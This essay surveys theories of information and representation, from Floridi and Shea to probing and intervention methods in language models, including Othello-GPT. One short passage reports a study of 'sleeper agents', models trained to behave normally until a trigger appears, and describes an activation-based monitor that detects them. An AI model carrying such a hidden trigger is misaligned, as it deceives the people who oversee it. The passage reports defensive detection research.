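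R therefore carries natural information about a horse even when a cow sets it off at dusk. But R also makes "horse or cow at dusk" more probable, so the disjunction problem remains. Scarantino and Piccinini don't claim to solve it. They use "nonnatural information" for what a representation carries, and say that this needs explaining as much as representation does.

### Truth, explanation and meaning

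A state can start or stop being information, in Floridi's sense, without any change in the system. Suppose that an activation in a language model means that the sentence "The city of Beijing is in China" is true. If the border moved tomorrow and left Beijing outside China, the same sentence would produce the same activation and the later layers would process it in the same way, but the activation would no longer be semantic information. Nir Fresco and Michaelis Michael argue in *Information and Veridicality* (2016) that the truth requirement is false if information is supposed to explain human cognition. Their reason, as De Medeiros reports it, is that people process information in the same way whether or not it is true. To explain what a model does with an activation, a researcher needs to know its content but not whether that content is true. Truth matters for judging whether the model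 has got something right.

Floridi's third condition requires only that data have a meaning, so he sets aside the question of how they acquire it. He calls that question "one of the hardest problems in semantics", and from 2005 he and his co-authors took it up separately. He holds that data can be meaningful even when nobody can read them. Egyptian hieroglyphs, for example, had a meaning before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone gave scholars access to it.

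That is plausible for hieroglyphs because Egyptians used them to write a language. De Medeiros considers a harder case, the Voynich Manuscript, an illustrated book in an undeciphered script. Its symbols are visibly distinct and follow patterns like those of a language, but no one can tell whether they are well formed without knowing the system they belong to, if there is one. De Medeiros concludes that Floridi's definition is circular, because being well formed already depends on a system of meaningful conventions. The objection is fair if the definition is supposed to explain how physical differences come to have meaning. Floridi says he isn't explaining this, so the argument shows a limit of the definition without refuting it.

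An activation has a weaker claim to meaning than either text, because no scribe wrote it and no community used it to say anything. Floridi mentions tree rings, which indicate a tree's age although nobody made them for that purpose, but he treats the idea that data can have meaning without an intelligent producer as a further thesis that his definition doesn't depend on. The definition also doesn't determine which differences in a network count as data, since a researcher could pick another layer or another direction through the same 4,096 numbers. Finding that activations differ between true and false sentences satisfies only the first of Floridi's conditions. A researcher would still have to show that this difference belongs to some code and means "true" in it before asking whether the network is informed or misinformed.

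## 2018: Information that makes a difference to the system carrying it

Floridi's definition assumes that a state has a meaning, but it is hard to derive that meaning by comparing probabilities. Three proposals from 2017 and 2018 consider both what a state correlates with and how well the system does by acting on that correlation. Millikan had already based content on past success, but these proposals also apply to networks of many internal states, and two of them include formulas.

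They are easiest to compare if the horse detector has payoffs. Suppose an animal runs forward when its internal state R comes on and otherwise stays put. Running earns 1 if there is a horse in the field, 0 if there is a cow at dusk, and −1 if there is neither. Staying put earns 0. R comes on for 90% of horses and never in an empty field, so the animal earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average.

### The states that keep a signal in use

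Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, begin with signalling games like those Skyrms studied. They accept that the changes a signal makes to probabilities are one kind of content. But those changes would be the same even if the receiver always responded with the worst possible action. They therefore define a second kind, functional content, which a signal has only if selection or learning keeps the behaviour of sender and receiver stable. Functional content consists of the states of the world that help explain this stability.

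To calculate it, they first find a baseline, which is the average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and always takes the best single action. Each state S then gets a weight for signal M:

weight of S = P(S|M) × (payoff in S − baseline)

Each state's weight is the smaller of the sender's and receiver's gains, or 0 if either does no better than its baseline. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1.

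In the example, the detector is the sender, the part of the animal that controls running is the receiver, and both get the same payoffs. Always running would give a payoff of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the best fixed action is to stay put, which makes the baseline 0. When R is on, "horse" gets a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "cow at dusk" gets 0.1 × 0 = 0. The functional content of R is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "horse", and R is false when a cow turns it on. If cows were worth as much as horses, the content would be ⟨0.9, 0.1, 0⟩, or "horse or cow at dusk", and R would be true for both animals.

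Shea and colleagues use the idea to explain deception. In one of their models, high-quality males always give a courtship signal, and low-quality males sometimes give it too. A female who receives the signal is equally likely to be facing either kind. The signal still means that the male is of high quality, because only then does mating in response benefit both partners. A low-quality male who gives it sends a false message, even though selection shaped him to do so. Birch had doubted that functions could account for cases like this.

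A small change in payoff can change the verbal summary more than the numbers. If running at a cow earned 0.01, the vector would be about ⟨0.999, 0.001, 0⟩, but in words R would mean "horse or cow at dusk". Some useful signals also have no functional content. For example, when R is off, the animal stays put and earns only the baseline, even though staying put keeps it from running in an empty field.

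The disjunction problem can also return when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. Shea and colleagues discuss a signal sent in two states, where the sender gains only in one and the receiver only in the other, so no single state explains the behaviour of both. Treating the two states as one would give sender and receiver a shared content, but they have no rule for when to do this that wouldn't also turn every ambiguous signal into a precise signal about something broader.

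### The correlation that explains success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops a theory for brains and other systems in which many internal states interact, without requiring a separate sender and receiver. It begins with what the system achieves. An outcome is a task function if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, in response to different inputs and in varied circumstances.
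- Natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has stabilised it, or someone designed the system to produce it.

Shea excludes designed functions from his explanation of where content originally comes from, because they depend on what the designer had in mind. Recent learning and survival can create functions, so a copy like Swampman would start without content but soon acquire some.

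An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The role is unmediated if the explanation doesn't also need a correlation between that condition and something else.

Shea illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a bench and stops at a charging point. One internal state, r, varies with the robot's position. Another, t, changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, which fixes the value of t. The robot subtracts r from t and uses the difference to set the speed of its wheels. If light fades along the bench, r also correlates with brightness, but brightness helps explain the robot's arrival only because it varies with position, so r represents position. If noise disturbs r and the robot stops in the wrong place, it fails because r misrepresents the robot's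 position.

This offers an answer to the distality problem. R may correlate more closely with a horse-like look than with horses, but its correlation with horses directly explains the animal's success. The look helps explain that success only because things that look like horses usually are horses. A lamp wired to R would also mean "horse" if it controlled the running. The data-processing inequality still guarantees that the lamp carries at least as much information about R as about horses, but the amount of information does not decide content on this account.

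Shea answers the disjunction problem similarly. R makes "horse or cow at dusk" certain, but cows contribute nothing to the payoff, so they don't explain why the animal kept responding to R. He adds that arbitrary disjunctions are generally poor candidates for causal explanations.

Shea also suggests asking which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger, though this test is fallible. A detector that came on for every horse and no cow would score 0.40, but it would score the same if it also came on for every cow. The test supports "horse" only if running at a cow lowers the score.

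Shea's view of what the frog's state represents is closer to Millikan's than to Neander's. He argues that the contents Neander assigns are bad at explaining failure. A toad that moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't flies will do badly, even though it correctly detects that they are small, dark and moving.

Another example is a frog that spawns in pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The plants explain why the frog's cues occur together, but its spawning succeeds because of the water. According to Shea, the frog's state represents water.

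Some indeterminacy remains, because "fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain a frog's success equally well. Shea accepts that nothing decides between them in such a simple system. More complex systems can narrow the options, because the contents of their parts have to fit together. If one state registers that most dots on a screen are red, and another registers what will earn a reward, an explanation works best when both are about the number of dots or both about the overall density of colour.

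The theory has more trouble ruling out contents beyond the horse, such as safety. Suppose foals survived by running towards horses because the herd protected them from wolves. R would then correlate with safety as well as with horses, and safety seems to explain the foals' survival more directly. Shea excludes "something that will promote fitness" because it merely restates that the behaviour worked, but "safe from wolves" is more specific than that. He also accepts that a kimu's state, caused by the sight of red, represents the direction free of predators. By the same reasoning, R might mean "safety this way". This difficulty doesn't show up in the payoff table because the table assigns the payoff to horses by stipulation.

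Content also depends on which explanations count as direct. Shea takes causal explanation to be objective, and argues that if it depended on people's interests, every science that uses it would have the same problem.

### Scrambling the correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for meaning in what a system does now and ignore its history. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. Semantic information in this sense is the useful part of a correlation, rather than a true message as in Floridi's account.

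Their method needs a measure of viability, or how well the system maintains itself. They use the negative entropy of the system's state after a chosen period. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms are alive, so if its state could be almost anything, it is probably dead. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Break the correlation between system and environment completely, let both run, and measure how far viability falls. This fall is the value of the information.
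2. Repeat this with partial scrambling. Each version merges some states of the environment, so that the system responds to all the merged states at their average rate.
3. Among the versions that leave viability unchanged, find the one that keeps the least mutual information. What it keeps is the amount of semantic information.

The content of an internal state is the set of probabilities it gives to the states of the environment after this last scrambling.

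Moving rocks between fields hardly affects whether they crumble within a year, so the information a rock carries about its field has little value. But moving birds away from the food they have hidden makes them more likely to die. In a simulation, Kolchinsky and Wolpert put food in one of five places and an agent in the middle one. The agent knows where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. It can reach food in any of the three central places without moving, though, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them, and only 1.37 of those bits are semantic.

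A simplified version for the horse detector uses the average payoff in place of viability:

| What the scrambling merges | Information kept (bits) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Horse and cow at dusk | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Cow at dusk and neither | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Everything | 0 | −0.04 |

If everything is merged, R comes on 40% of the time whatever is in the field, and the animal gets 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.04, so the correlation is worth 0.40. If only horses and cows are merged, R comes on with probability 0.8 for both, and the animal gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Telling horses from cows therefore accounts for 0.04 of the 0.40.

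Every merger in the table lowers the payoff, so all 0.69 bits are semantic. The content of R's "on" state is then a 90% chance of a horse and a 10% chance of a cow, which isn't the same as "horse".

Which distinctions matter depends on the value of running at a cow. If it were 1, merging horses with cows would lose no value, and only 0.61 bits would be semantic. If it were −1, merging cows with the empty field would lose no value, so the animal would need to know only whether there was a horse, and 0.57 bits would be semantic. The whole correlation is worth 0.40 in all three cases, so we can't tell from its total value which part the animal needs.

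The 0.04 also depends on how the scrambling works. The animal loses it because averaging lowers R's response to horses from 0.9 to 0.8, not because it mistakes cows for horses more often. A detector that came on with probability 0.9 for both horses and cows couldn't tell them apart, but it would still score 0.36. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim there is a single best way to scramble.

Their account of error is weaker than the other two. They say a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. But R's information has positive value, and the account doesn't explain why R would be wrong on the particular evening when a cow turns it on. The account also doesn't solve the distality problem, since the content is a set of probabilities for the whole environment, including both the light and the horse.

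### Who decides what counts as survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that give a system a goal from outside, including those that use payoffs, because the resulting information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Yet they concede that in their own framework the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend this on the grounds that viability applies to any physical system, that almost any other goal requires continued existence, and that scientists may be able to derive the function from the system's dynamics.

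Later work describes viability as less dependent on the researcher's choice. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky (2025), call it an emergent property of the system's own dynamics. But researchers still have to decide which property to measure. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) chose expected lifetime for a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out.

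The forager turns towards food that its sensor detects. Sowinski and colleagues added random errors to the direction of these turns and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The errors made little difference to how long the forager lived until they reached a critical level, which the researchers call the semantic threshold. Beyond it, lifetimes fell sharply because the forager had lost precision that it needed.

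Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisyworld, a model planet whose living things help regulate its conditions. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which develops the planetary case, notes that practical applications need simpler definitions of viability and simpler scrambling methods. Researchers have proposed experiments with synthetic cells, but results so far come mainly from models in which the modeller has already specified what counts as survival.

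### Whether a trained network has functions of its own

During training, an algorithm scores a neural network's outputs and adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. On Shea's theory, there is a good case that this gives the network task functions of its own, because training is a form of learning from feedback and keeps internal states that help produce better outputs. Shea mentions artificial networks as a case where useful correlations develop while the system is being tuned.

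It needn't matter that people chose the score. Experimenters also decide which responses earn a monkey some juice, but the monkey's learned behaviour still has a function. Similarly, an engineer may have built the charging robot, but the robot's own success in recharging set the value of t.

The opposite answer is that training is only an indirect way to design something. The developers wanted certain outputs and used an algorithm to get them, so the functions are theirs, and any content that depends on those functions is derived from their intentions. Also, unlike the monkey, the network doesn't need anything the score provides.

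Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives this view some support. Scrambling the link between a network's inputs and the world for an hour would leave its stored weights intact, just as moving a rock leaves the rock intact. Over a year the result could differ, because developers withdraw models that perform badly. The result therefore depends on the period and on whether the "system" is the stored weights, a running copy or the whole service. *Position* (2025) also questions whether agents built from language models have a stable enough identity to count as agents in the usual sense. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) adds that a system can persist and depend statistically on its surroundings without maintaining itself.

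Some researchers are building artificial agents that can die. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes one that has a bodily state and learns to use language through the consequences of using it. Such an agent is a better candidate than an ordinary network for having viability of its own, although its designers still decided what would count as dying.

The two answers differ mainly because the theories have different requirements. Shea requires a history in which success stabilised an outcome, which trained networks plausibly have. Kolchinsky and Wolpert require that the system's continued existence depend on the information, which is doubtful for most networks. Shea's requirement is more useful for assessing a claim that an activation means "true", because researchers can investigate what training rewarded and whether a correlation with truth helped the network get that reward. However,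 a network may get much the same reward for being right about the world as for predicting what people write, and the reward would then not determine which of the two the activation is about.

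## 2016–2022: Measuring the information in a network's activations

Every theory of content needs facts about what a network's internal states correlate with. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers working on language gathered many such facts, mostly without reference to the philosophers. Their main tool was the probe, a small model trained on a network's activations. Successful probes were harder to interpret than they first seemed, and attempts to fix the method changed what people meant by "the information in an activation".

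### How probing works

Most early probes looked for grammar. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" but a verb in "they love Paris". To find out whether a network's activations distinguish the two, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and record its activations for each word in a large set of sentences, leaving the network itself unchanged.
2. Label each word with the property of interest, usually by taking sentences that linguists have already annotated.
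3. Train a probe to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new sentences.
4. Compare the score with a baseline, such as the score of a probe on a network with random weights.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest total. Other probes are small neural networks with hidden layers, which can combine activations in more complicated ways. According to Barez and colleagues, this work found many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network, as if a probe only read what was already there.

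Baseline results were an early sign of trouble with probing. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for part of speech and got 97.8% of the tags right. When they replaced all the weights above the model's word-level layer with random ones, a probe still got 95.7% right.

### Why every layer has the same information

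Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that the aim of probing should be to estimate the mutual information between a property T and an activation R. A probe's loss gives a bound on it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average surprise of the correct label under the probe's predictions. This can't be lower than the uncertainty about T that really remains once R is known, so if H_q(T|R) is the loss,

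I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

The two sides differ by the probe's error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For English, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech. Because a better probe gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex, although most researchers preferred simple ones.

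They also showed that the quantity they were estimating reveals very little about the network. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they can't contain less either, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. Every layer for which this holds therefore contains the same amount of this information as the sentence.

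Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs produce different activations, since a coincidence among so many possible values would be extremely unlikely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later supported this assumption. It proved that in the kind of network behind most chatbots, different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. The paper also reported no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and presented an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's activations. Someone could still engineer an exception, for instance by giving two words identical starting values.

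The proof also applies to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their activations carry as much mutual information about a sentence's grammar or truth as a trained network's do, so mutual information alone can't show that a network has learned anything.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. They defined the gain as the extra information BERT provides over fastText, as a share of the initial uncertainty.

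| Task and language | Initial uncertainty (bits) | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 12.2% |
| Grammatical relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.2% |

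BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText on grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb, in all eleven, with the largest gain in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the part of speech of most words is easy to guess, so the task is a poor test of how a model handles context.

The negative gains are more revealing. BERT's activations identify the word, so they can't contain less information than fastText's do. The probes had done a worse job of extracting it. The experiment was designed to measure how much information was present, but it had partly measured how hard that information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues ended by calling for a proper definition of "ease of extraction". Three attempts at something like one already existed or appeared that same year.

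### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. As an example of the problem, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could learn to answer "verb" whenever it recognizes "walk", without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

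Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Grammar is no help with this control task, so the probe has to memorize the tag for each word. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer above the word level, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

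Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. On ELMo's next layer, the linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do well on the earlier layer partly because words are easier to identify from its activations.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so it's odd to penalize a probe for doing it well. They also pointed out that the ideal probe for a control task would be a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on them, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. The objection is partly right because the tag depends on which word is present, and the activations contain that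 information, but the probe still has to learn each random tag.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts that could raise a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average advantage was about 0.28 for a LLaMA model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

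### The cost of learning the labels

Voita and Titov measured both a probe's final score and the effort needed to reach it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe can predict the labels from the activations, she can send fewer bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to send it to him count too. The total number of bits is called the description length.

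In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any help. Both of them then train the same probe on what Bob has received so far, and she uses its predictions to shorten the next block. If there are K possible labels and the first block contains t₁ of them, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If the probe becomes almost perfect after 50 of them, Alice sends little more than 50 bits. If it takes 500, she sends at least several hundred, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

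Another version, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to describe the labels given the probe. On ELMo's first layer above the word level, it needed 85 kilobits for real parts of speech and 470 for random tags. Accuracy was misleading at the word level, where the probe did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. Of ten probe designs tested at this level, eight were more accurate on random tags, but none gave them a shorter description length.

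Researchers still use both codes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them in much the same terms. But Alice and Bob must first agree on a type of probe and a way of training it, so a description length also depends on the learner they choose.

### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence part of the definition. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

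Let V be a family of decoders, meaning the prediction methods that someone is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any decoder in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve when given nothing. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V includes every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it, as decryption does.

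For example, suppose a network reads statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is not in France". Its first layer contains two numbers, A and N. A is 1 if the named city is in the named country, and N is 1 if the statement contains "not". Each is 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. A statement is true if exactly one of the two numbers is 1.

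A and N together determine whether the statement is true, so they carry 1 bit about its truth. But a linear decoder, which turns a weighted sum of A and N into a probability, does no better than chance. A counts in favour of truth in plain statements and equally against it in negated ones, so no single weight on A works for both. The same applies to N.

Suppose the second layer keeps A and N and adds a number B, which is 1 when A and N are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Then A + N − 2B is 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, so a linear decoder can distinguish them.

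| | Mutual information with truth | Usable by a linear decoder | Usable by a decoder with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Second layer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A linear probe trained only on plain statements would classify them perfectly in the first layer by reading A, but it would get every negated statement wrong. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though that doesn't show that the model computes truth this way.

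Xu and colleagues tested their measure, usable information, on 20-frame videos of moving digits. With a neural network as the decoder, it was enough to put all the frames in order. When the digits moved deterministically, mutual information was the same for every pair of frames, so it couldn't be used to order them. Usable information could still order frames fewer than nine steps apart. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare networks.

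### A fact about the probe as well

In the example, the network has combined A and N by its second layer. To read truth from the first layer, a probe has to combine them itself, which a probe with a hidden layer can do. A probe's result therefore depends partly on the probe, which is why Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare probes to "craftspeople", whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers.

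Engineers sometimes try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a system's features by training the features against a decoder that tries to recover the attribute. On three standard datasets, Xu and colleagues found that features which hid the attribute from one family of decoders often revealed it to another. Whether the features contained information about the attribute therefore depended on which family of decoders was considered.

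Usable information is objective, because whether a particular reader can extract it is a matter of fact. But Dretske had a somewhat different notion in mind, since he thought information exists whether or not anything can read it. A theory of content based on usable information would have to say whose ability to read it counts.

The natural choice of decoder is the rest of the network, and linear probes are popular partly as a substitute for it. Baker and colleagues warn that, at least in brains, a linear probe can miss information that neurons can use, because single neurons can do more than add up their inputs. A probe can also find information that neurons can't use, because each neuron has few connections and many of the sums the probe can compute may not be available to any of them.

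Limiting the decoder could help with the distality problem, because the data-processing inequality need not hold for usable information. Suppose an early stage scrambles a number and a later state unscrambles it. A simple decoder may be able to read the number from the later state but not compute the scrambled form from it. The later state then has more usable information about the original number than about the scrambled form, even though the number is more distant.

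Measuring usable information does not solve the disjunction problem. The horse detector's state R is either on or off, so even the simplest decoder can extract all the information R carries. R therefore still carries more usable information about "horse or cow at dusk" than about "horse".

### Carried, usable and used

Baker and colleagues distinguish three senses of "represents" that are often conflated. In the weakest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about. In a stronger sense, the information must also suit the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. In the strongest sense, the system must actually use it. They don't treat any sense as better than the others, since each serves different research. In an informal poll they held at a 2024 conference, some researchers reported thinking about representation in a stronger sense than the one they publish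 on, and none reported the reverse.

Information can be in a usable format without suiting a particular goal. A rat's brain might contain easily decoded details of the texture of a maze's walls, which don't help it find food there. The same details might become useful if the rat decided to climb out.

Goals also make it possible for a representation to be wrong. People sometimes see faces in electric outlets. If part of the brain responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces, then in the weakest sense it would represent "face or outlet". But if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. This is close to Shea's answer to the disjunction problem, except that here the researcher has to assume what the task is.

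Baker and colleagues also allow for errors that arise from format. A linear decoder may misclassify a borderline case even though the activations distinguish it. It's less clear that the activations misrepresent the case, because a better decoder would remove the error without changing them.

The user of the information can also be outside the system. A security device could use a person's brain activity as a password, whatever that activity means to the brain. Safety monitors for AI models are also outside users. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. A direction in the model's activations, based on contrasting answers such as "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, separated triggered from normal behaviour with a score above 0.99 out of 1. The monitor could work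 as long as it could read the information, whether or not the model itself used that direction.

Barez and colleagues accept probing as a source of hypotheses and as evidence that information is present, but not as evidence that a model uses it. They also warn that a low score does not show that the information is absent. Their recommended standards include control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, and results from several random starting points and data splits.

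Researchers have to intervene on a system's internal state to show that the system uses the information in it. When a person judges which way a field of dots is moving, many parts of the brain may carry information about the direction without contributing to the answer. Neuroscientists came to regard one area, MT, as representing motion partly because interventions there changed monkeys' decisions. The equivalent test for a language model is to change an activation and see whether the model's output changes as it should if the activation represents what researchers propose.

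## 2023–2026: Testing whether a network uses the information

Since about 2023, philosophers and researchers in interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, have tried to specify what evidence is needed, beyond a successful probe, to show that a network represents something. Most of their tests intervene on the network's activations.

### Three criteria and their experiments

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

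- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Many philosophers already accept something like these criteria, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition. Her main contribution is an experimental test for each one.

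In Harding's hypothetical example, a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state inside BERT can both represent and misrepresent a word's part of speech. People explain real failures in the same way.

A successful probe for part of speech is enough to meet the first criterion. To test the second, Harding defines an "ablate" intervention, which edits an activation so that probes become less certain about the property. If BERT uses the information, its judgements should get worse after this edit.

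Two conditions make this difficult. The edit must disrupt the predictions of every probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, because nobody knows exactly how those layers use an activation. Harding suggests that such probes should probably be linear and no larger than necessary. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, because the same activation carries many kinds of information and damage to another kind could make BERT fail.

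The edit also has to cause the kind of error expected from losing the information it removes. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. An edit that removes information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, its performance may suffer, but this is not evidence that it was using information about number.

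A "modify" intervention pushes the probes' predictions towards a label the researcher chooses, and a "correct" intervention pushes them towards the true label. In the example, the researcher edits the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the probability stays the same, the explanation fails for that activation.

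The result of this test can depend on how the researcher measures success. For example, a cow at dusk might turn on the horse detector R, which makes the animal run. The researcher corrects R by switching it off, so the animal stays put and earns 0. If running at a cow would have earned −1, the correction helps, and the test detects that R misrepresented the cow as a horse. If running at a cow would have earned 0, as in the original example, the correction makes no difference and the test finds no error, although R was still wrong on Shea's theory. Harding allows for such cases because she expects misrepresentation to harm performance typically, but not always. She also stipulates the task, so her test detects errors relative to a standard the researcher supplies.

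Real experiments only approximate these interventions. One method removes every direction from which a linear probe can decode the property, but a nonlinear probe may still decode it, and the removal may damage other information. Another method replaces an activation with one from a different sentence. This corrects an error only if the copied activation represents its own sentence correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to know. Researchers also can't control for every other property. Harding thinks that when two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

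### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in about 20 million randomly generated legal games, each given only as a list of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

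Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on a copy of the model with random weights.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified a chosen square as having the other colour, then ran the later layers. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits also worked for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce, so the model was probably not just recalling similar games.

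This comes close to Harding's "modify" intervention and is good evidence that the model uses the information. For a "correct" intervention, researchers would start from the rare positions where the model predicts an illegal move and test whether correcting its internal representation of the board also corrects the prediction.

The linear probes had done badly because of how the squares were labelled. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then got about 99% of the squares right in the later layers, and adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. These labels suit the model's task because the rule for a legal move, stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs", is the same for both players.

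A square is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn. As with negated statements, a linear probe can't combine the two facts but a probe with a hidden layer can, which is why the larger probe succeeded with the original labels.

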